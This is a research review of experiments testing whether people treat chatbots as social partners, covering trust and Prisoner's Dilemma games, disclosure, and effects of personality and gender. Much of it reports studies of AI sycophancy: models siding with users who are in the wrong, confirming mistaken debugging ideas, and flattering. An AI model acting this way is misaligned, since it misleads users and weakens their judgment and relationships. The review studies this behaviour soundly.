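The Trust game is a cleaner test of whether people return a favour, and researchers have run it with both human and AI partners. The first player can end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player to choose the outcome. The second player can then take 70 points for each of them, or keep 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The points are worth money, and the players meet only once. A second player who cooperates gives up 30 points to repay someone who took a risk, and has nothing to gain from it later.

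Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared 600 people in Japan with 604 Americans from their earlier experiment. About a third of each sample played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The table shows the share of people who cooperated.

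| Role | Country | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | United States | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, first player | Japan | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player | Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |

In one-shot games, Americans did not return favours to a machine as they would to a person. First players trusted an AI as readily as they trusted a person, but second players were less than half as likely to repay an AI's trust as a person's. Suspicion cannot explain this, because the second player chooses after the AI has cooperated. Karpus and colleagues call this pattern algorithm exploitation, meaning a greater willingness to take advantage of a cooperative machine than of a cooperative human.

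Karpus and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they describe algorithm exploitation as absent in Japan. Japanese second players also repaid the AI ten percentage points less often than they repaid a person. The difference was not significant, but the confidence interval runs from slightly better odds of cooperating with the AI to odds only a third as high as with a human. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, and most of it comes from the Trust game. Among Prisoner's Dilemma players who expected their partner to cooperate, the gap was also smaller in Japan, but the difference between the countries was not significant.

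Guilt followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans did feel bad about exploiting a human. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may not think exploitation can hurt a machine, in which case keeping the money would not really break the norm. The difference between countries also fits learned social scripts better than an evolved bias that everyone shares.

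The AI these players faced cooperated with the same probability as the human players had, and was not a chatbot. The instructions described it as developed to be sensitive to outcomes in the way people are. The Japanese data date from the summer of 2021, before most people had used a language model.

People can also exploit machines more than humans while cooperating with both at similar rates. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), participants cooperated with humans 52 per cent of the time and with AI agents 49 per cent, a difference that was not significant. But participants who defected against an AI were more likely to expect their partner to cooperate than those who defected against a human. People who defect against a human more often expect the other person to defect too, so they are partly protecting themselves.

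### Playing against a language model that talks

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 participants at two British universities play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each participant played seven games, and after every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another round. Most played against the language model GPT-5.2 and knew it. One group could not communicate with the model, one chatted with it once before each game, and one chatted with it before every round. A fourth group chatted with another participant before every round.

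Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds, even though it opened almost every game by cooperating. A single chat before the game raised this to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round raised it to 85 per cent.

When players could chat before every round, those paired with the AI cooperated about eight percentage points more often than those paired with another participant. That would reverse the "machine penalty", the usual finding that people cooperate less with machines. But the difference was only borderline significant, and no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three games. The two groups also came from different universities, and the chat window stayed open for 120 seconds with the AI, to allow for server delays, but only 40 seconds with a person. The data support the more modest conclusion that people cooperate no less with an AI when they can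 chat with their partner. They cannot show that chatting removed a penalty, because no group of humans played each other without chat.

People may cooperate at high rates in this game out of self-interest rather than as a social response. A player who defects against a cooperating partner earns 37 points instead of 30, a gain of 7. If the partner then defects for the rest of the game, the player gets 17 points per round instead of 30, a loss of 13. Each round has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so the player can expect four more rounds and a loss of 52 points. GPT-5.2 mostly copied the player's previous move, and after a defection it punished for longer than people did. A selfish player who understood this would usually cooperate, and one conversation may be enough to make it clear.

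That difference in incentives probably explains much of the contrast with the American Trust game, where players lose nothing by exploiting the AI. This explanation also fits the pooled results, in which strategic play was similar with machines and people but generosity differed.

The way people cooperated did depend on the partner. Anwar and Georgalos estimated that 40 per cent of people with a human partner played tit-for-tat, which means starting with cooperation and then copying the other player's last move. Almost nobody seemed to play that way against the AI. Instead, 40 per cent cooperated with it unconditionally, compared with 15 per cent with a human. The AI so rarely defected first that the two strategies would usually have produced the same moves, and Anwar and Georgalos warn that their estimates cannot cleanly separate them. The estimates therefore only tentatively suggest that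 people reciprocated with humans and were simply generous to the machine.

The conversations differed less than Shechtman and Horowitz's results suggest. People wrote more about payoffs and credibility to the AI than to another participant, but they sent it no less social or emotional content. The fourfold gap reported in 2003 may have narrowed because current chatbots hold a better conversation. However, the studies classified messages differently, and the longer chat window gave people more time to be sociable with the AI.

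Some evidence suggests that conversation does more than show people where their own interest lies. Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025) in which communication also raised cooperation with language models in one-shot games, where the model cannot punish anyone later. They also cite three experiments from the same year in which cooperation fell when participants knew they faced an AI. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of such research, treats the machine penalty as a recurrent finding that depends on conditions. It describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people cooperated less with a bot once they knew it was one, although it behaved cooperatively. So far, people seem to keep cooperating when they can talk to the machine and will meet it again, and to cooperate less when they can take advantage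 of it once and leave.

### Confiding in a machine

Zhou and colleagues' pooled result for self-disclosure is close to zero, so people appear to reveal about as much to a machine as to a person. This seems to conflict with the older finding that people disclose more about sensitive matters to a computer. But that difference may be limited to embarrassing topics, in which case averaging across many kinds of questions would shrink it.

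The pooled result also seems to conflict with Shechtman and Horowitz, who counted self-disclosure among the friendly remarks that people made more often when they thought they were talking to a human. Participants volunteered comments such as "I'm a vegetarian" while discussing how to survive in the desert. People may answer a machine's questions as openly as a person's but see little reason to tell it things unprompted. If so, how much they disclose depends largely on what the machine asks, and two chatbots could draw out very different amounts from the same user.

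Moon instead found that people tend to disclose more after the computer has disclosed first. We cannot tell from equal amounts of disclosure overall whether people still return a chatbot's confidences, or whether they do so as readily as with a friend. Testing that would require an experiment that varies how much a chatbot reveals and how much a human partner reveals. Liang, Shi and colleagues varied the chatbot's side in *Dialoging Resonance in Human-Chatbot Conversation*, using a recommendation chatbot with three levels of self-disclosure. Until someone compares both sides with current chatbots, we won't know whether reciprocal disclosure is as strong with a machine as with a person.

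## Do people like machines that flatter and agree with them?

Flattery is the CASA finding most directly connected with ratings, since the original claim was that people think better of a computer that praises them. Today's chatbots often praise their users and agree with them, which AI researchers call sycophancy when it comes at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. In several recent experiments, people used a sycophantic chatbot and then rated it, so this evidence is newer than that on reciprocity. The samples are also much larger than those of the 1990s.

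### Praise that people knew was empty

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people cooperate with a computer on a task. *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, a Japanese article on how a computer's messages affect users' moods and choices, describes the task as a guessing game. The participant thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed the animal.

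The computer gave one group sincere praise, another group flattery, and the rest generic feedback. Participants in the flattery group knew that the praise had no connection with how well they had done. Compared with the generic feedback group, they were in a better mood, thought they had performed better, evaluated the interaction more favourably and had a higher regard for the computer. Participants who received sincere praise responded in much the same way. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person.

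The evidence that empty praise works is stronger than the evidence that it works as well as sincere praise. With about 14 people in each group, a difference had to reach nearly 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for sincere praise. It also had no human flatterer, so the comparison with people relies on earlier psychology research.

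According to the Japanese article's summary of that earlier research, flattery between people improves the listener's mood even when the listener knows it is false. It also makes people like the flatterer and accept the flatterer's suggestions, but the liking does not appear when the flatterer is plainly trying to be liked. The praise from Fogg and Nass's computer had no obvious motive, because participants knew that it did not depend on anything they did. Users can see a motive for flattery from a chatbot whose maker wants people to keep using it, at least if they think about the maker.

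### Is a chatbot's flattery the same thing?

Fogg and Nass's participants had no good reason to treat the praise as information. Chatbot users have more reason to, because a chatbot responds to the details of what they wrote, so its praise looks like an assessment. Users who rate such an answer highly may be enjoying the compliment, as people did in 1997, which is clearly the kind of mindless response that CASA describes. Or they may believe the praise, which isn't clearly a mindless response.

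Modern sycophancy also includes agreement, which differs from praise. A chatbot can call a business plan brilliant while listing its flaws, or confirm a false belief without giving a compliment. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a broader behaviour they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspectives or self-image. A model that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" contradicts the user's statement but still tells the user something welcome.

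Unlike the 1997 computer, chatbots partly adapt their sycophancy to the individual. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of everyday chatbot use from 38 American students, who averaged 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without this background. Adding a user profile, like those kept by chatbots with a memory feature, raised the rate of overly agreeable advice by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even after synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user, so some of the increase may come from conversation length alone.

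The effect Fogg and Nass described therefore overlaps with the one Cheng and colleagues found, but is not the same. In a closer modern test of Fogg and Nass's claim, researchers would tell people beforehand that the chatbot praises everyone. Cheng and colleagues did not tell people this, so their results combine the pleasure of affirmation with the effect of whatever people learned, or thought they learned, from it.

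### Higher ratings for taking the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, sided with users. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of prompts was general requests for advice, where human advisers endorsed the asker's action in 39 per cent of cases. Another was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by design, while the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases. The 49 per cent figure is probably a difference in percentage points, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

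The models also responded to a collection of statements about deception, illegality and other harmful behaviour. They endorsed the action in 47 per cent of the replies that explicitly approved or disapproved, but a typical model gave such a reply to fewer than a quarter of the statements. The models were clearly more indulgent than people, but they did not endorse half of all the harmful behaviour that users described.

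Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts, again adapted from posts whose writers the forum had condemned, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had adjusted the chatbot to be either sycophantic or not, and the sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did.

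The table shows how far the sycophantic reply or chatbot moved people's answers on scales from 1 to 7, compared with the critical one.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source also varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
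| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

So people thought better of the adviser that left them less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis of these messages, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirmation.

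In the live chats, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its quality about a third of a standard deviation higher than the other group rated theirs. In a random pair with one participant from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would give the higher rating about 59 times in 100, ignoring ties. This advantage is modest and comes from one conversation. The "dependence" in the paper's title is based on people's stated willingness to return, since the researchers did not track whether they did.

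The experiment that varied the source included the comparison that Fogg and Nass lacked. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Participants rated the supposed human higher, by 0.64 points for quality and 1.09 points for integrity. Yet Cheng and colleagues found no significant evidence that affirmation worked better when people thought it came from a human. This fits the CASA claim better than the generosity results do, since people there treated machines and humans very differently. Judging by the confidence intervals, though, an experiment of this size could have missed a difference of about half a point in how much affirmation raised quality ratings.

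Some of the effect seems to come more from persuasion than from enjoying flattery. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who considered the adviser more objective were more strongly influenced by it. People who believe an impartial adviser has examined their case and found them blameless have reason to feel they are right and to rate the advice highly. They can make this mistake about the machine's reliability without any social habit being involved.

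A more serious limitation is that none of the three experiments had a neutral reply. They compared only approval and disapproval because readers often took attempts at neutrality as approval. The ratings may therefore reflect a liking for affirmation, a dislike of criticism, or both.

### How much agreement do people want?

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic system received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the 33.3 per cent it would have received in an even split. The order in which people tried the systems made no reliable difference.

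In explaining their choices, people who picked the sycophantic system were much more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging system more often said its advice was the most objective. So people chose agreement mainly for how the conversation felt, which is closer to the 1997 effect than to the persuasion in Cheng and colleagues' results. Still, nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two systems.

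Other evidence suggests that the appeal of agreement levels off. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of a chatbot from the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline version had no special instructions. They instructed the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits, remain respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. One sycophantic version supported the user but could gently raise concerns, and a stronger one put agreement ahead of accuracy.

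Two hundred people, each assigned to one version, discussed content moderation, the four-day working week and single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the objective version scored lower than the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures. The strongly sycophantic version scored an estimated 0.03 points above the baseline for respect and about 0.12 points below it for satisfaction. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small increase in ratings for the sycophantic versions, but there is no sign of an increase as large as the drop for the objective version.

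One possible explanation is that the ordinary baseline model was already so agreeable that more sycophancy could add little. On one benchmark, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent for the objective version and 89.5 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one. In another test, a scripted user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version still ended up with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the baseline and 8.7 per cent for the strongly sycophantic version.

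Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on the benchmarks and approval in conversations about policy, where there was often no correct answer for the chatbot to abandon, so their results don't show that these participants preferred falsehoods. In their second study, 198 other people used the same four versions to improve two emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

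Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, also found no preference for extra agreement, in a much larger sample. Their 1,510 participants each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, choosing an investment or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident about their leaning. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62 per cent supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for the more sycophantic one.

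People rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again, though this difference was only borderline significant. That choice is better evidence than a stated intention because it had a small chance of determining which chatbot they got later. All three differences are tiny, but the sample was large enough to detect a preference for more sycophancy if there had been one of any practical size. The model made more difference, since people rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o.

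Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply roughly as much validation as users want. All 102 other models they tested raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and they found no upward trend since 2024. But their experiment did not include a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so it cannot show whether people would have liked such a chatbot better or worse. The results for Naveed and Fain's objective version suggest they would have liked it less, at least if it was also blunter.

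The 500-person experiment, in which people preferred the sycophantic system, is harder to reconcile with a plateau. Its "neutral" system may have been less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot, in which case people were comparing less agreement than usual with the usual amount or more. People also tried the three systems one after another, which makes differences in manner easier to notice. And people probably welcome agreement more when discussing their own lives than when discussing a tax estimate.

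The subject may also help explain why the two largest studies give such different impressions of the harm. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82 per cent of the 249 experts they surveyed had predicted that it would push them further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot had almost no effect in either direction.

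This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' findings because the studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic conversation with no conversation, while Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with criticism. Even a biased adviser can mention something a person has overlooked, so a sycophantic chatbot can be more helpful than none and still be much less helpful than one that sometimes disagrees.

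### Being heard and being agreed with

Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as how much it agreed. Participants may have rated the objective version lower because it disagreed with them, or because of how it did so. If people dislike only the manner, developers who use ratings to improve a chatbot can make it more tactful without changing its judgments. If people dislike the disagreement itself, developers will sometimes have to choose between good ratings and good judgment.

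In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) distinguish sycophancy from conversational receptiveness, a concept from social psychology. Receptive language shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view, for example by acknowledging it, hedging one's own claims or pointing out common ground, but it does not require giving up one's own position. If a user likes a poem that a model would otherwise judge to be poor, a receptive answer can acknowledge the poem's appeal and still criticise it, whereas a sycophantic answer would change the assessment to match the user's.

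They tested this with 200 participants, who read Reddit posts and compared two replies to each. Both replies concluded that the poster was in the wrong. One was an original reply from a person or a model, and the other was a version that a model had rewritten to be more receptive, with almost the same length on average. Participants rated the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the rewritten comments, and would rather take a problem of their own to whoever had written those comments.

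Sympathy for the person being criticised does not explain this preference, because participants who agreed that the writer was in the wrong preferred the rewritten human comments slightly more, by 1.66 points. However, rewriting may also have made the comments more fluent, and Reddit comments are easy to make more polite.

The gain was only 0.13 points for replies written by a model, which were already considerably more receptive than the human ones and so had less room to improve. Taking the user's side raised the ratings of Cheng and colleagues' live chatbot by 0.46 points, also on a seven-point scale. The two figures are only roughly comparable, since Isley and colleagues' participants saw both replies side by side and Cheng and colleagues' participants used only one chatbot. But they suggest that once a chatbot is tactful, agreeing with the user raises its ratings more than extra tact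 does.

In one of their experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also wrote some replies in a warm, human-like style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. Siding with the user significantly raised quality ratings, but the warm style had no significant effect. Warmth differs somewhat from receptiveness, because a friendly reply can still ignore the other person's reasons. Even so, a pleasant manner cannot fully explain why sycophantic replies get higher ratings.

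Isley and colleagues' participants judged replies to strangers, and tactful criticism is easier to appreciate when it is aimed at somebody else. Researchers still need to test a chatbot that tells participants about faults in their own behaviour, tactfully to some and bluntly to others, to measure how much tact can make up for an unwelcome verdict.

The distinction also affects how researchers measure sycophancy. Common automatic measures count validation, indirectness and a positive tone as signs of it. When Isley and colleagues rewrote human comments to be more receptive, the scores for social sycophancy rose substantially, even though the verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases. These measures therefore pick up some ordinary tact, and the rates at which they find models validating users are probably better evidence about tone than about deference.

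Developers may find it difficult to make a model more receptive without also making its verdicts more favourable to the user. When Isley and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to be more receptive, the models' verdicts also moved in the user's favour. The verdicts barely changed when each model first wrote its answer and then reworded it.

### Does flattery still work when people notice it?

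People can miss even a large amount of unhelpful agreement. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 undergraduates tried to fix errors in two machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that confirmed their mistaken ideas and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. On average, they achieved 49 per cent of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5 per cent with the sycophantic one, which was not reliably better than leaving the program alone.

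Despite that gap, participants rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. When interviewers asked whether the chatbots had differed, only 7 of the 24 described anything related to sycophancy. Others attributed differences to how they had phrased their questions.

With a sample of 24, the experiment could have missed moderate differences in ratings. Participants did rate the correcting chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives, and they thought their programs had improved more with it. But the difference in results was large enough that, if they had been rating the chatbots by how much they helped, the helpfulness ratings should have differed clearly. Either the students could not tell good advice from bad, which is likely for beginners, or they valued the agreement enough to make up for the worse advice. The experiment does not show which explanation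 is right.

Most people can probably recognise sycophancy when they are thinking about it, but often miss it when they are thinking about something else. In one experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than the less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. But they were answering questions about uncritical agreement, so they knew what to look for. Bo and colleagues' students, by contrast, were busy with a difficult problem and did not know enough to see which of their ideas needed correcting.

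Whether noticing sycophancy lowers people's trust in a chatbot seems to depend on the form it takes. The scale measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately. People trusted chatbots less when they rated them as more obsequious, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in two analyses. Excitement correlated with higher trust, at about 0.25, and uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust. These results suggest that people are warier of a chatbot that grovels than of one that never contradicts them, but people may also call a chatbot obsequious because they already distrust it.

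An experiment by Sun and Wang supports this reading. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Sun and Wang found that agreement without flattery increased trust in an AI system. Jain and colleagues also report that agreement raised trust when the model was less friendly. Agreement in a neutral tone looks like an independent judgment that matches the user's own, but when compliments come with it, the user can easily explain it as the chatbot trying to please.

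Some users distrust chatbots that flatter them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' discussions of ChatGPT and found complaints such as "I can't trust its evaluation". Some people lost motivation and doubted their work when they realised that their confidence had come from flattery. Others welcomed the validation, and many described the chatbot as an easily available form of therapy. Problems with trust came up in only about 1.3 per cent of the discussions, but this figure doesn't show how many people flattery affects, because those who haven't noticed it wouldn't complain about it.

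The students in Bo and colleagues' experiment were just as divided about the chatbots they used outside it. Several treated an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning that the answer might be wrong, and one would "rather have the chatbot be rude". Two others said that a friendly tone encouraged them to ask questions. A general suspicion of agreeable chatbots does not seem to offer much protection, since few of the students had noticed that the chatbot in the experiment was sycophantic.

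The distrust of obsequious chatbots is consistent with Fogg and Nass's finding that people enjoyed praise they knew to be empty, because knowing that praise is automatic is different from suspecting that it is a tactic. The 1997 participants knew that the computer was not responding to them, so they had nothing to resent. A chatbot that calls every question brilliant seems to be responding to the user, but dishonestly, which makes it more like a human flatterer whose motive is obvious.

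The experiments suggest that sycophancy raises ratings most when the chatbot agrees with the user about something personal instead of criticizing them. It raises ratings little if the chatbot is already agreeable, and effusive praise can lower them. Raters will probably mark down the crudest flattery without being told to, but they are much less likely to mark down a calm, well-argued answer that wrongly tells them they were right.

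## Do people judge chatbots by personality, gender and team?

The CASA researchers also claimed that people respond to what kind of social partner a computer seems to be, as well as to its flattery and agreement. They tested this by varying the computer's personality, the gender of its voice and its team membership. People rated the computer differently even though it gave them the same information. This is a concern for anyone who collects ratings of answers, because raters are supposed to judge the information.

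### A machine with the user's own personality

People tend to like others who resemble them, which psychologists call similarity-attraction. *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995) tested this on 48 people, classed as dominant or submissive by a standard personality test. Each person worked through a desert survival problem with one of two computers. The dominant computer made assertions, gave commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive one asked questions, made suggestions, expressed little confidence and went second. Both gave the same underlying information, in replies the researchers had written in advance.

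People whose computer's personality matched their own rated it as friendlier and more competent. They were also more satisfied with the interaction and their own performance. The gap, estimated from the test statistics, was about one standard deviation for competence and 0.6 for friendliness. With 24 matched and 24 mismatched people, a difference had to be almost 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the friendliness result was barely significant, and both estimates are probably too high.

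The competence result matters most for raters. The dominant and submissive computers received similar competence ratings on average, but how competent each one seemed depended on who was judging it.

Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, tested similarity-attraction with language models. They recruited 100 people for each of three experiments and told them they would be talking to an AI. Everyone chatted with two versions of the model, then answered six questions about each, such as whether they felt similar to it, enjoyed the conversation and felt understood. A person's "affiliation" with each version was their average answer on a scale from −2 to 2.

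In the first experiment, one version of GPT-4 imitated an anxious person and the other a calm one. The 89 people in the analysis generally felt closer to the calm version, by about 0.8 points. This gap was smaller for people who were more anxious themselves, though they may still have preferred the calm version. The paper gives this correlation as 0.22, but the significance level and effect size reported with it would fit a value nearer 0.27.

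The second experiment compared an extroverted version of the chatbot with an introverted one, and the analysis covered 97 people. The more extroverted people were, the closer they felt to the extroverted version, with a correlation of 0.28. But introverts felt no closer to the introverted version than extroverts did. Castiello and colleagues suggest that a calm or introverted character is harder to convey in a short chat. The result reproduces only half of the 1995 finding, in which the preference for a similar personality ran in both directions.

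In the third and most direct experiment, which the researchers preregistered, 100 people first completed a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). GPT-4.1 then adopted a personality with either the person's own scores or the exact reverse. People felt 0.57 standard deviations closer to the version that matched them, and 64 per cent preferred it.

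Similarity may not be the reason for this clear preference. The mirroring AI also wrote more positive messages than the reversed one, by a full standard deviation. People tend to describe themselves as fairly agreeable and emotionally stable, so the reverse of a typical participant is disagreeable and nervous, and almost anyone might prefer the mirroring AI. Agreeable participants showed the strongest preference for their own mirror image, which both similarity-attraction and a universal liking for agreeable chatbots would predict. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having each person also talk to the mirror image of someone else who is equally agreeable.

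Another problem is that Castiello and colleagues told participants the aim was to find out whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person. This prompted participants to apply human standards to the AI, whereas CASA predicts that people do so without prompting. The researchers also didn't ask whether the AI was competent, so their experiments didn't test the most important result from 1995.

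A machine can resemble its user only if people perceive its personality in roughly human terms. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Artificial Personality Model*, using three experiments with 395 people and several text chatbots. They began with seven proposed dimensions of machine personality: three from the Big Five, plus humour, honesty, artificiality and serviceability. They then used factor analysis to find which questionnaire answers rose and fell together and so appeared to measure the same thing.

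The human traits of agreeableness and conscientiousness partly applied to machines, but extraversion did not emerge as a distinct dimension. In the third experiment, a standard questionnaire for human personality gave unreliable results with no interpretable structure. Changing the chatbot's personality still affected how satisfied people were, whether they intended to keep using it, and how strongly they felt they were dealing with a social being.

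These results are compatible with the finding about extroverts, since a lively chatbot can appeal to lively people even if they don't distinguish its liveliness from, say, its friendliness. But the results make it harder to say what it means for a chatbot to have the same personality as its user, because a chatbot instructed to match the user's personality may not seem to the user to match it.

Dregger and colleagues also describe a rival hypothesis, that people prefer a machine whose personality complements their own, so a disorganised person might want a highly organised assistant. Isbister and Nass found support for this in 2000, five years after the experiment on dominant and submissive computers. Dregger and colleagues suggest that both hypotheses could be true, depending on whether the machine acts as a friend, a consultant or a salesperson. That is plausible, but the combined theory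 can explain almost any result unless researchers specify beforehand which role should produce which preference.

Similarity-attraction has therefore held up for liking, though the size of the effect with chatbots is uncertain and may be well below 0.57. No modern study has adequately tested whether similarity also affects how competent a chatbot seems.

### Gendered voices, names and styles

*Are Machines Gender Neutral?* (1997) found that people judge a computer's expertise by stereotypes about the gender of its voice. Nass, Moon and Green had a computer tutor people aloud on subjects that included computers as well as love and relationships. The participants then took a test and rated the computer.

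A recent conceptual replication did not find this pattern. Eighty-five students at a Californian university learned facts about the same two subjects from an app with modern synthetic voices, one male and one female, then rated its competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likability. The voice's gender made no reliable difference to any rating on either subject. But students who heard Spanish-accented voices gave lower ratings for competence, knowledge and helpfulness than students who heard American-accented ones, although both groups remembered the facts equally well. The experiment could have missed a small gender effect, but it showed that people can still apply a stereotype to a synthetic voice.

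One possible reason for the change is that a female voice no longer makes people think of a woman. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites research in which people sometimes regarded female-voiced assistants as neutral, or as something different altogether. It also reports that around 70 per cent of voice assistants offered only a female voice. Many users may have come to hear it as the normal sound of an assistant.

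Stereotypes about warmth may have persisted more than those about expertise. *Understanding the enhanced social presence of female virtual conversational agents* (2024) reports two studies in which female agents seemed more sociable, and therefore more socially present, than male ones. Perceived competence did not explain the difference. In the study that conveyed gender through words, the effect also depended on the customer's gender.

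People can detect gender in how text chatbots write, even without a voice. In *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), 1,060 American adults each held five three-minute chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. A hidden instruction set how masculine or feminine the model should seem, on a scale from 0 ("very masculine") to 6 ("very feminine"). Participants knew they were talking to an AI and rated each chat partner on the same scale.

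Participants' ratings followed the models' instructions but stayed closer to the middle. Chats in the feminine styles had longer replies, exclamations such as "aww" and endearments such as "sweetie", while the masculine ones were shorter and more direct. Models instructed to be neither masculine nor feminine scored 2.73 on average, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. The subject of the chat also affected the ratings. At the masculine end of the scale, people perceived chats about sport as the most masculine and those about relationships as the least. One participant rated a "very feminine" partner as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts. People were partly inferring a chatbot's gender from what it knew, the reverse of the inference people made about computers in 1997.

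But people can recognise a gendered style without judging an answer by it. Fadaei and colleagues asked participants to rate gender after every chat, so they cannot tell whether anyone would have thought about gender unprompted. They also did not ask how good the answers were. In their explanations, some participants called the feminine style warm or cheerful, while others found it annoying. Some described the masculine style as logical and others as rude, so one rater may reward a style that another dislikes.

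The clearest evidence that a partner's gender changes how people behave comes from an experiment that varied only the partners' labels. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, 402 people in Britain played one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas against partners labelled as human or AI and as having one of four gender identities. The table shows how often people cooperated.

| Partner's label | Human partner | AI partner |
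|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Does not identify with a gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |

People cooperated more with female partners than with male ones, by 23 percentage points when the partner was supposedly human and by 15 when it was an AI, so the bias extended to machines, though perhaps in a weaker form. People's predictions of what their partner would do help to explain the bias. Among those who defected against a male partner, human or AI, 82 per cent expected him to defect too. Nearly half of those who defected against a female partner expected her to cooperate, so they were knowingly exploiting her. This exploitation was most common with female AI partners.

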